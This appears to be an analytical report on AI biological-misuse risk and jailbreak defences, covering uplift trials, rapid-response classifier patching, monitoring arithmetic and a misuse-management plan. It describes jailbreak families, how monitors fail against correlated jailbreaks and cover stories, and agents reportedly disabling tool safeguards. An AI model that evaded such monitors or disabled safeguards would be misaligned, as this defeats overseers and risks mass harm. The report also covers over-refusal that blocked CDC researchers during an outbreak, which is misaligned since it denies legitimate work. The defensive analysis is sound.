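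The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes two dangers that match the division Anthropic and OpenAI make. AI can lower the barriers to entry, so more people can do what experts already can, or it can raise the ceiling of harm by letting experts do something new.

The developers' terms for the weaker attacker cover people with very different levels of expertise. A person with a science degree is a novice in Anthropic's sense, but may know much more than the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which assumes little or no experience in the field. A model could help the first person enough to cross a threshold while being nearly useless to the second. Thresholds would be easier to compare if developers stated how much laboratory experience they assume the attacker has.

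Working scientists are harder to classify, because a developer can meet its lower threshold and still have weak protection against experts such as the toxin researchers in Anthropic's report.

Companies also have discretion in applying the thresholds. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Anthropic added stronger safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, and gave its reasons in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Acting before there is proof makes sense when the harm could be irreversible, but it means that a developer's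 safeguards are not themselves evidence of how dangerous its model is.

### What novices gain in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI systems did better than most biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. But written tests don't measure whether a beginner could follow the advice in a lab.

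Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher.

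The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that participants had to succeed at each core task in turn, so their overall chance of success was very small and one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of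 detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the possibility that AI made success less likely, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely for those models and users.

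The gain may have been so small because participants lacked tacit knowledge, the kind that people acquire by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The models could also have given bad advice. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the analysis found that the models were frequently wrong and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues also report many errors in the DNA assembly task. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it without users gaining any practical skill.

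The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants got a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't have to join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and a persistent misuser might work for years. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so good safeguards don't explain the small gain. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

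### Do experts gain more?

An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a useful follow-up question and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack all three skills, which would explain why people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. If so, experts might gain more from the same model.

Some company trials point this way. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, average accuracy in planning tasks rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored nearly twice as well on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In another trial, which Anthropic reported in 2026, 33 such experts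 had to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though no plan was judged fully workable.

These were written exercises, and the companies tested their own products. Apparently no published trial compares experts with and without AI in a laboratory, which is a serious gap given the people described in Anthropic's threat report. Even so, the results make it hard to conclude from the novice trial that AI adds little to biological risk in general.

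*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position on what skilled people can do. It says that current tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. A small biotech company, for example, used AI to redesign a harmless virus to carry genetic treatments into the brain. But the article argues that AI tools can't invent an entirely new virus, and that nobody can manufacture one without the biological supply chain.

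AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, could change this. The Frontier Model Forum expects them to help beginners choose and run specialised biology programs, and to help experts combine many such programs in one project. It also reports experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into a single program. A developer that checks only the text of a conversation could miss the dangerous part, which might be spread across the agent's code and its use of other tools.

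Even if AI helps experts more than beginners, experts aren't necessarily the greater danger, because there are far fewer of them and a scientist with a salary and a family may have little wish to start an epidemic. But experts start much closer to success, so a modest improvement for them could matter more than a large one for somebody who still can't keep cells alive. The two groups also require different safeguards, because a classifier can often recognise a beginner's request for a known weapon, but an expert's request may be identical to one from a vaccine laboratory.

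### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that many people want to use biological weapons, since mass murder by disease is a strange ambition and offers no profit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI*, a commentary on Anthropic's threat report, argues that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. This is true of misuse in general but goes too far for biological weapons, because Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

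Another sign of interest is that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal. Biology and terrorism experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate", and OpenAI banned the accounts. Most of these users may have been curious, frightened or writing fiction. One serious user could be enough to pose a threat, but the number of questions doesn't show whether any of the users were serious.

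AI may also increase the number of willing attackers. Some people who might like to cause an epidemic have presumably never tried because it seemed impossible. Dozens of experts told the New York Times that AI is one of several advances that have increased the number of people who could cause harm (reported in The Star, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). The rarity of past attacks is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so than if they had stayed as difficult to carry out.

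The novice trial gives some support to another doubt, that most attackers will fail for lack of hands-on skill. But attackers need that skill only if they have to do the work themselves. The Star points out that companies sell synthetic DNA online and that scientists can divide sensitive work among private laboratories, with a chatbot managing the arrangements. New American rules on ordering synthetic DNA should make this harder, but biosecurity specialists have given them only tempered praise, and RAND warns that several of the measures it proposes would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

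Open-weight models may be the most awkward problem for a developer with strict safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, tested several of them with colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says that they were quite comparable in capability to the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". An attacker who can do this gains little from jailbreaking a well-protected model, because the relevant uplift is only what that model provides beyond the best one available for download.

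This objection is strong, but safeguards on hosted models still help. An attacker has to choose a suitable open-weight model, modify it and run it, and not everyone will. The bird flu researcher, for example, kept using older Claude models. If hosted models are even several months ahead of open-weight ones, strict safeguards also delay the spread of their most dangerous abilities. That delay is worth much more if governments use it to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance.

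The objection also applies to releasing open-weight models. Anderljung and Hazell note that a developer can't undo such a release, even if severe harm follows. A company that expects its model to cross a weapons threshold therefore has more reason to withhold the weights than to conclude that safeguards are futile. Guerra adds that obtaining information is one small step on a long path to an attack, and she wants obstacles along the whole path. Even a perfect jailbreak defence would therefore be only one part of biosecurity.

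### Forecasts of biological risk

Nobody has observed an AI-enabled epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even with AI that capable, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept such models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders.

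These estimates suggest that strong safeguards could save many lives. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, a yearly risk of 1.5% means an average of 1,500 deaths a year, and a risk of 0.4% means 400. But the 0.4% estimate assumes that several measures work together, including keeping equally capable open-weight models unavailable, so it doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreak protection.

Forecasts in this field can also be badly wrong. Before the novice trial, experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Both groups did much worse, and the main result didn't show the predicted advantage for AI. People who overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory may also overestimate the risk of an epidemic. But forecasters have also underestimated how soon AI would do well on virology tests.

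Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major biological, chemical or cyber attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. These predictions could be more useful to a developer than a single probability because they bear on where to put the safeguards, but nobody can check them until an attack happens.

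### What strictness costs

The harm safeguards do to legitimate users is easier to observe than the attacks they prevent. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens. The Next Web reports this in one sentence, without details of the delay or its effects. Even a short interruption is worrying during an outbreak, because the researchers' questions are urgent and likely to resemble an attacker's.

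One of Anthropic's safety leaders said the company tolerates "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Leong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic's latest models reject dual-use biology requests entirely. By contrast, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company's models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

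Even an accurate classifier blocks many legitimate users when attackers are rare. Suppose ten out of ten million biology conversations come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones would stop nine or ten of the attackers, but it would also block about 50,000 harmless conversations. That might be justified to prevent an epidemic, particularly if most of the blocked users can find the answer elsewhere, but it clearly would not be to prevent a minor harm such as a rude poem.

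Safeguards that inconvenience scientists are harder to justify if attackers get through anyway. The Next Web reports that Cisco, a technology company, tested 15 models from five developers and obtained information about biological weapons with success rates from 8% to 88%. That range matters more than the fact that no model is fully resistant. Safeguards that fail 88% of the time may barely slow an attacker. If the rate is 8%, each attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who can keep trying has a better than 8% chance of eventually succeeding.

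Developers can avoid blocking some legitimate research by giving verified scientists access to answers that others can't get. The CDC's staff should be among the easiest people to verify, so their case supports quick exemptions more than weaker safeguards for everyone. A small, little-known university laboratory would have more trouble proving that it is legitimate. Verifying an affiliation also doesn't rule out misuse in biology, because a scientist with a genuine affiliation may still work for a weapons programme.

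## How does rapid response work, and how well does it do in tests?

A developer that reserves its strictest safeguards for the worst harms has to patch many other jailbreaks. Patching is only useful if an update based on one or two examples also stops the next version of the same attack. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well updates do this, and researchers have since tested other defences that a developer can keep updating after release.

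### From one jailbreak to a new classifier

The rapid response cycle starts when the developer finds a jailbreak that worked, perhaps through monitoring or a report from a paid researcher. A classifier trained on this one example might learn to recognise only its topic or exact wording, and anyone who used the same trick to ask about something else would then get through.

The developer therefore has a language model write many variants of the jailbreak, which Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, and told it to summarise how the jailbreak worked and then write a similar one for the new request. They did this 1,000 times for each kind of attack, with many different requests. The variants use the same method on different topics, which presumably helps the classifier learn to recognise the method.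 Some variants were poor copies. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request about building a bomb, but wrote one about building a device that warns the neighbourhood of an emergency.

Next, the developer retrains the classifier. Peng and colleagues continued training Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants plus an equal number of harmless requests. The harmless ones came from WildChat, a public collection of user requests to ChatGPT. Without them, the classifier could get a perfect score in training by blocking everything.

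The last step is to set the threshold. The classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and blocks any request that scores above the threshold. Suppose the old classifier blocked 2 of every 1,000 harmless requests, and the retrained one blocks 10. The developer can raise the threshold until the new classifier blocks only 2 again. Some jailbreaks with middling scores will then get through, but any remaining improvement comes from better telling jailbreaks apart from harmless requests, rather than from blocking more requests overall. Peng and colleagues set the threshold this way, using their training data.

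Rapid response doesn't change the model that answers users. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate classifier much more often.

### RapidResponseBench

The benchmark uses six kinds of attack, which involve automated rewording, disguising a request as another task, telling the model to behave differently, very long prompts, gradual escalation over several messages, and encoded text. Peng and colleagues used these to build three sets of attacks. The first supplied the examples the defences learned from. The second contained new attacks of the same kinds, and the third contained altered versions, to imitate people who change a jailbreak after a developer blocks it. Each set covered 100 requests from AdvBench,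 a standard list of harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set.

They ran the attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2 checked the requests to all three. They compared five defences, all using the generated variants.

| Defence | What it does with the jailbreaks and variants | How it did |
|---|---|---|
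| Retrained classifier | Continues the training of Llama Guard 2 on them | Best on both familiar and altered attacks, with very little effect on harmless requests |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write patterns and blocks any request that matches one | Cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much of this on altered ones |
| Small classifier on numerical summaries | Converts each request to a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on these | Also did much worse on altered attacks |
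| Examples shown to the classifier | Gives Llama Guard 2 the five most similar known jailbreaks with each new request | Lost less on altered attacks than the text patterns did |
| Added reminder | Appends text to the user's request that steers the model away from the jailbreak | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones, but gained little from more variants |

After seeing one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts had succeeded before the update, about 2 would succeed afterwards with a familiar attack and 32 with an altered one. Both results are impressive after so few examples, but fairly simple changes to the jailbreaks preserved about 16 times as much of the original success rate.

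Proliferation accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over the familiar and altered ones, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at writing variants per family. For the comparison without proliferation, Peng and colleagues filled the training set with repeated copies of the observed jailbreak, so both classifiers trained on equally large sets and the gain came from the variety of the examples. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model they tried to the strongest reduced attack success by around 40%, and some of the steps in between brought no improvement. This helps developers, because generating more variants is easier than finding a much better model to write them.

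All five defences refused more WildChat requests than the original system did, although the increase was minimal for the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues note that this test may make the classifier look better than it is, because Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat before and may have partly learned what WildChat requests look like during retraining. WildChat had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably contains few questions like those of the CDC researchers whom Claude's restrictions blocked during the hantavirus outbreak. A classifier that rarely refuses WildChat requests could therefore still block virologists.

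### Attackers who react

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance. This reasonably imitates someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum, finds that it no longer works and edits it a little. A more persistent attacker could instead try one version after another against the new classifier and keep whatever got through. Against such an attacker, the reduction would probably be smaller than 93.6%.

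In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by training a classifier against an automated attacker that adapts to it. In each round, the attacker looks for disguises that the current classifier misses, and the classifier then trains on them. Proliferation, by contrast, only produces variants of jailbreaks that the developer has already seen.

The attacker also disguises harmless requests, and the classifier has to learn to let those through. Jailbreaks often have odd formatting or a strange premise, so a classifier whose harmless training examples are all plain might start to block anything odd, including a novelist's opening chapter. Training gives equal weight to errors on the disguised requests and on the plain originals, which is meant to keep the classifier from getting worse at ordinary requests as it gets better at unusual ones.

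The resulting classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across several safety benchmarks and let through nearly all the harmless requests on standard tests. Qi and colleagues report that it did better than every other classifier they compared it with. A more important limitation than the missed 5% is that such a classifier learns from one particular attacker, and people may think of attacks that this attacker doesn't.

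Earlier research gives some reason for concern about this. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with the attacker learning from its failures. The defender was the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. When Qi and colleagues tested the released versions of this defender and of a similar one with their own newer attacker, the attack success rate was above 92% for all of them. A defence that learns to stop the attacker it was trained against can therefore still fail against a different one. The same may happen to the DARWIN classifier once somebody builds a better attacker, although its developers could then continue the training with that attacker.

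There is less evidence about how human attackers respond to patches. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attacks in the online game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded their virtual bank account, and tried to trick the models that guarded other people's accounts. The game showed players the full text of every attack they received so they could repair their defences. When players returned within a week of a successful attack, they changed their defences 78% of the time. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

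So patching helped against real people who were free to change their approach, but it fell far short of a complete fix. The effect would probably differ in size for AI companies. In this test, the players rewrote instructions by hand, most of the guards were versions of GPT-3.5, and the thieves were after play money. A company can retrain a classifier on thousands of variants, but it may also face attackers with much stronger reasons to persist.

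The game also shows a danger in sharing jailbreaks. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for comparable attacks the player had never received. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Rapid response works better when people report jailbreaks and companies warn one another, but a report that contains a jailbreak's full text also gives its readers a working attack. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique and leave out the text. That seems sensible for public warnings, but the team writing the patch will usually need the original.

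Peng and colleagues themselves warned that attackers who know how a developer updates its safeguards may be able to exploit the method. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning with experiments in which attackers could turn the update process against the classifier it is meant to improve. More careful checks before each update would reduce this risk, but the time they take would lengthen the exposure window. A developer that automates the whole cycle to save a few hours may be taking a bigger risk than one that has a person look at each update first.

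### Jailbreaks that nobody notices

A developer has to find a jailbreak before it can patch it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, when there is time for slower and more expensive checks than during the conversation. In their tests, a language model judged which attacks had worked, and the researchers gave the defences successful examples directly. In practice, finding the first example could take longer than the rest of the cycle, and Sangfor still relies on people for that step.

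Piet and colleagues studied whether a classifier could keep up with new jailbreaks without this help. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Classifiers therefore get worse if developers don't update them, although the decline here was slow.

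They then let the classifier label each week's requests itself and retrained it on those labels. With false alarms held at one in 1,000 harmless requests, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. This method would reinforce the classifier's mistakes if it labeled new jailbreaks as harmless, but each new jailbreak probably resembled older ones enough for the classifier to label it correctly.

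However, the method needed enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even with three times as many false alarms. A classifier retrained on human labels from the same starting point missed 0.2%.

The slow change in jailbreaks also partly reflects how Piet and colleagues built the collection. Around 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for their favourites. They used each prompt's votes to estimate how often people would have used it, and combined the prompts with different harmful questions. This imitates casual users fairly well, since they mostly copy what is popular. But a persistent misuser might avoid popular jailbreaks because developers know about them. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either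 don't know about the classifier or don't try to get round it, and they leave out attacks that take several messages.

Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the training data. Of the attacks that obtained harmful answers, the self-trained classifier caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Self-training fails in this situation because a classifier that doesn't recognise an attack can't label it correctly.

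For such cases they built a second system, called active monitoring. When an answer looks harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the original question. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers those too. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. This should work even when a new universal jailbreak looks unlike any earlier one, because it still has to unlock harmful answers. Active monitoring caught 51% of one new kind of attack and 79% of the other. It also found three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained classifier had missed in the main collection.

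This partly solves the detection problem that Peng and colleagues set aside, but active monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 10,000 false alarms, which is a lot of work for human reviewers. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the system to alert analysts, not to retrain classifiers automatically. The system also tends to miss narrow jailbreaks, because a prompt written for one question may not work with ten others. Its first step looks for text that a general moderation tool flags as harmful, so it might miss a calm, technical answer about laboratory methods.

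Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several other ways the company finds jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations and hires other firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also offers $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for those that work on more questions and produce better answers.

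These rewards can also help test the monitoring. Anthropic says it will check how well its monitoring classifiers identify participants in the reward programme who get past the safeguards. This is a good test of whether successful jailbreaks can be detected afterwards, because the participants' reports show the company what its monitoring should have found. Criminals are harder to catch because, unlike researchers who want to be paid, they have a reason to hide. They might stop after a few questions or mix them with ordinary conversation.

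### Weapons questions and cover stories

The requests in RapidResponseBench come from AdvBench and are about general wrongdoing, such as identity theft and breaking into networks. The judge decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether it would help someone finish a difficult project. Anthropic found in its own tests that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so these results may not hold for specialised questions about weapons. For those questions, the benchmark could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. When people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers, the answers usually contained less detail than an unrestricted model's, but a simple attack success rate would count many of them as full successes.

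Evidence about patches for weapons safeguards comes mainly from Anthropic. The company says it can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days. An attack that reveals a more basic problem may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. The company decides how quickly to act and which fix to use based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how many questions it works on, how good the answers are, what the fix requires and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

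Anthropic reported in May 2025 that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against its weapons safeguards and that it had effective fixes for all of them. This is more relevant to dangerous misuse than a result on AdvBench. However, it is a company's assessment of its own product, in a report with parts removed. It concerns jailbreaks that testers found before release or handed over for a reward, so it can't show how long a jailbreak would keep working if its inventor kept it secret. Whether ten days is fast enough depends on what an attacker can do in that time.

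Every test described here also uses attacks with some method that a classifier can learn to recognise, a limitation that is harder to fix with better benchmarks. Cover stories like those in Anthropic's threat report have no such method, so proliferation isn't much use against them. A language model could easily write 1,000 variations on a false story about a vaccine project, but a classifier trained on them would learn to block vaccine researchers. Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data, as Qi and colleagues do, wouldn't help when the honest and dishonest requests are identical.

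## When does a patch come too late?

Even if a classifier can learn to recognise a jailbreak, a patch can't take back the answers that users get during the exposure window, the time before the developer blocks the jailbreak. A ten-day window may be short enough against a fraud that takes months to pay off, but it is far too long against someone who needs only one answer.

The attacker's project takes time as well. Rapid response is enough if the developer can usually finish the patch before the attacker finishes the project, or if the attacker can do little harm before the patch is ready.

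### Conditions for relying on patches

The developer has to notice a jailbreak early, ideally before anyone does harm with it. Peng and colleagues think developers can do this more easily through monitoring if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious people. If a paid researcher reports a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before any criminal finds it, there is no exposure window. Judging by the hobbyists described earlier, many discoverers seem fairly harmless. It is harder to tell whether attackers use similar methods, because those who keep a method secret are the most likely to be missing from the records.

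Developers also have to release the fix quickly. Retraining a classifier may take only hours, but a company could lose days if nobody knows who can approve the update. Peng and colleagues call for clear procedures and for testing and release systems that can respond automatically. They warn that future jailbreaks may be harder to fix than those in their benchmark. A developer can then suspend accounts or block a whole topic while it works on a proper fix. These crude measures shut out legitimate users, but they shorten the time attackers have to use the jailbreak.

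Patching works best when a single failure does little harm. If a jailbreak helps criminals steal $5,000 a day, patching it after two days instead of ten limits the losses to $10,000 instead of $50,000. With a weapon, the harm may depend on a single answer. An attacker who needs a hundred answers may be unable to do any harm with ninety-nine, until the last one makes the whole attack possible. A patch could prevent the attack if it comes before that answer, but might achieve nothing against that attacker if it comes even a day after.

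Serious harm should also require a long series of exchanges. Anthropic relied on this when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards. It aimed them at universal jailbreaks that let attackers consistently extract long chains of weapons help, rather than at single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. The time between exchanges matters too. Someone who can write a hundred questions in advance can send them all in an afternoon. If each question depends on the result of the previous experiment, a hundred questions may take months, which gives the developer far more time to react.

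Finally, rapid response works better if attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests before they use it on dangerous ones. Casual users and hobbyists probably do, since minor requests are most of what they want. A careful attacker has good reason not to, and can practise on an open-weight model that no developer monitors. Trial runs also help only if the developer's monitoring covers them, and a classifier built to catch weapons questions may not flag a request for a rude poem. Peng and colleagues raise this condition but give no evidence of how often attackers meet it, so a developer shouldn't count on the warning.

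### The arithmetic of detection

A long series of exchanges gives the developer many chances to catch the attacker. If monitoring detects each harmful exchange independently with probability p, an attacker completes n exchanges undetected with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, the attacker has a 95% chance of completing one exchange undetected and about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of completing two.

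| Exchanges needed | Unseen if p = 1% | Unseen if p = 5% | Unseen if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

A monitor that detects only 5% of harmful exchanges still catches 99.4% of attackers who need a hundred exchanges, but it misses most of those who need five. To catch 99.4% of the attackers who need five, it would have to detect about 64% of harmful exchanges.

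The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a jailbreak that evades the monitor once will probably evade it every time. If one attacker in ten has such a jailbreak and the monitor detects 5% of everybody else's exchanges, about 10.5% of attackers complete a hundred exchanges undetected, almost 18 times as many as the simple formula gives. Raising p for the other nine hardly helps, because nearly all the successful attackers are people the monitor can't detect.

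A good cover story can have the same effect on human reviewers. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports the company's statement that sophisticated attackers know it is looking for them and use the dual-use nature of biology to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'". A reviewer who accepts that somebody is working on a vaccine will probably accept many more questions about it too.

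The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude before being banned. If each message had carried an independent 5% chance of detection and immediate action, the researcher would almost certainly have been stopped within the first 1,000. Many of the messages may have been harmless, and Anthropic may have noticed the researcher well before it acted. Either way, the large number of messages gave little protection by itself.

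### Detection without action

An alarm stops an attack only if someone acts on it before the attacker finishes. For example, an attacker might need 100 exchanges, manage 20 a day, and face a monitor that detects 5% of them. If a reviewer takes three days to examine an alarm and suspend the account, the attacker completes another 60 exchanges in that time, so the first alarm has to come within roughly the first 40. The chance of that is 87%, compared with a 99.4% chance of an alarm at some point in the 100 exchanges. A five-day delay would reduce the chance of stopping the attack to zero.

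Tests of monitoring can easily miss this problem. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) replays a stream of prompts to a monitor that raises an alarm when jailbreaks from a new source appear. The system then escalates all later prompts, and every escalated jailbreak counts as stopped. The paper acknowledges that this assumes escalation prevents the harmful answer, and that it didn't test a human review service. The attackers in the replay also don't react to the alarm. The test can therefore show how soon a monitor detects a new source, but a real service would also have to measure how long its staff take to respond.

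*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends that companies regularly practise their response and record how long they take to contain an attack, a measure called time-to-contain. A developer can contain an attack before patching the jailbreak, because it can suspend a suspicious user without yet knowing how the method works. A quick suspension can make up for a slow patch as long as only a few people have the jailbreak. Once the jailbreak is public, the developer also has to patch it.

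### Managing misuse without robust models

In a January 2024 post on the website of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a developer can manage catastrophic misuse even if its models remain easy to jailbreak. The argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* relies on how many exchanges an attacker needs, and it treats biological weapons and cybercrime differently.

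For biology, Greenblatt imagines a small team without top experts that gets stuck trying to make a weapon, as perhaps happened to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A model could help such a team past its obstacles by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. He assumes this would take at least hundreds of exchanges, possibly thousands, but says he isn't a biosecurity expert and could be wrong. He doubts that 1 to 30 exceptionally good answers would help a great deal, but calls this a possible crux. It matters because, with a 5% chance of detection per exchange, 21% of attackers would complete 30 exchanges unseen (see the table above).

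Greenblatt's plan starts with removing biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. Scientists who need this knowledge use a separate service, which requires a passport or similar ID and charges perhaps five times the usual price. The higher price discourages unnecessary use and helps pay for monitoring. The biology model should refuse to help with weapons, but he thinks it only needs to be about as robust as GPT-4 or Claude 2.

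Several AI monitors then check the exchanges, each seeing different information. One might read only the request, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase of both. Human experts review the exchanges that the monitors rate as most suspicious. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer permanently bans the user and refers the case to the FBI or a similar body. Even someone who only attempts a jailbreak gets a permanent ban and possibly a lawsuit.

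In Greenblatt's example, humans can review only 0.1% of exchanges, and the monitors flag just 5% of a competent attacker's exchanges for them. If the attacker needs 100 exchanges, the reviewers still have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. On a service with a million biology requests a day, reviewing 0.1% would mean 1,000 reviews a day, which is expensive but possible. The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise what they find and act before the hundredth exchange.

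Greenblatt says the plan would fail if an attacker could consistently jailbreak both the model and the monitors. He hopes this will be very hard, because the attacker has to fool several different monitors and can't try many times without being banned. He also suggests running a random selection of monitors on each exchange to save money. This could make detections more independent, because a method that fools one selection may fail against the next. It wouldn't help if all the monitors had the same weakness, which might happen if they were built on similar language models.

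He proposes to test the plan with several red teams that include both biologists and language model experts. They would know the plan's general design and could practise on an imitation built from open-weight models. The plan passes if they can't complete around 50 varied weapons queries without a very high chance of getting caught. This test is useful because it can reveal shared weaknesses that the formula ignores. Clymer and colleagues likewise have red-team members record how many harmful requests they get answered in a given time.

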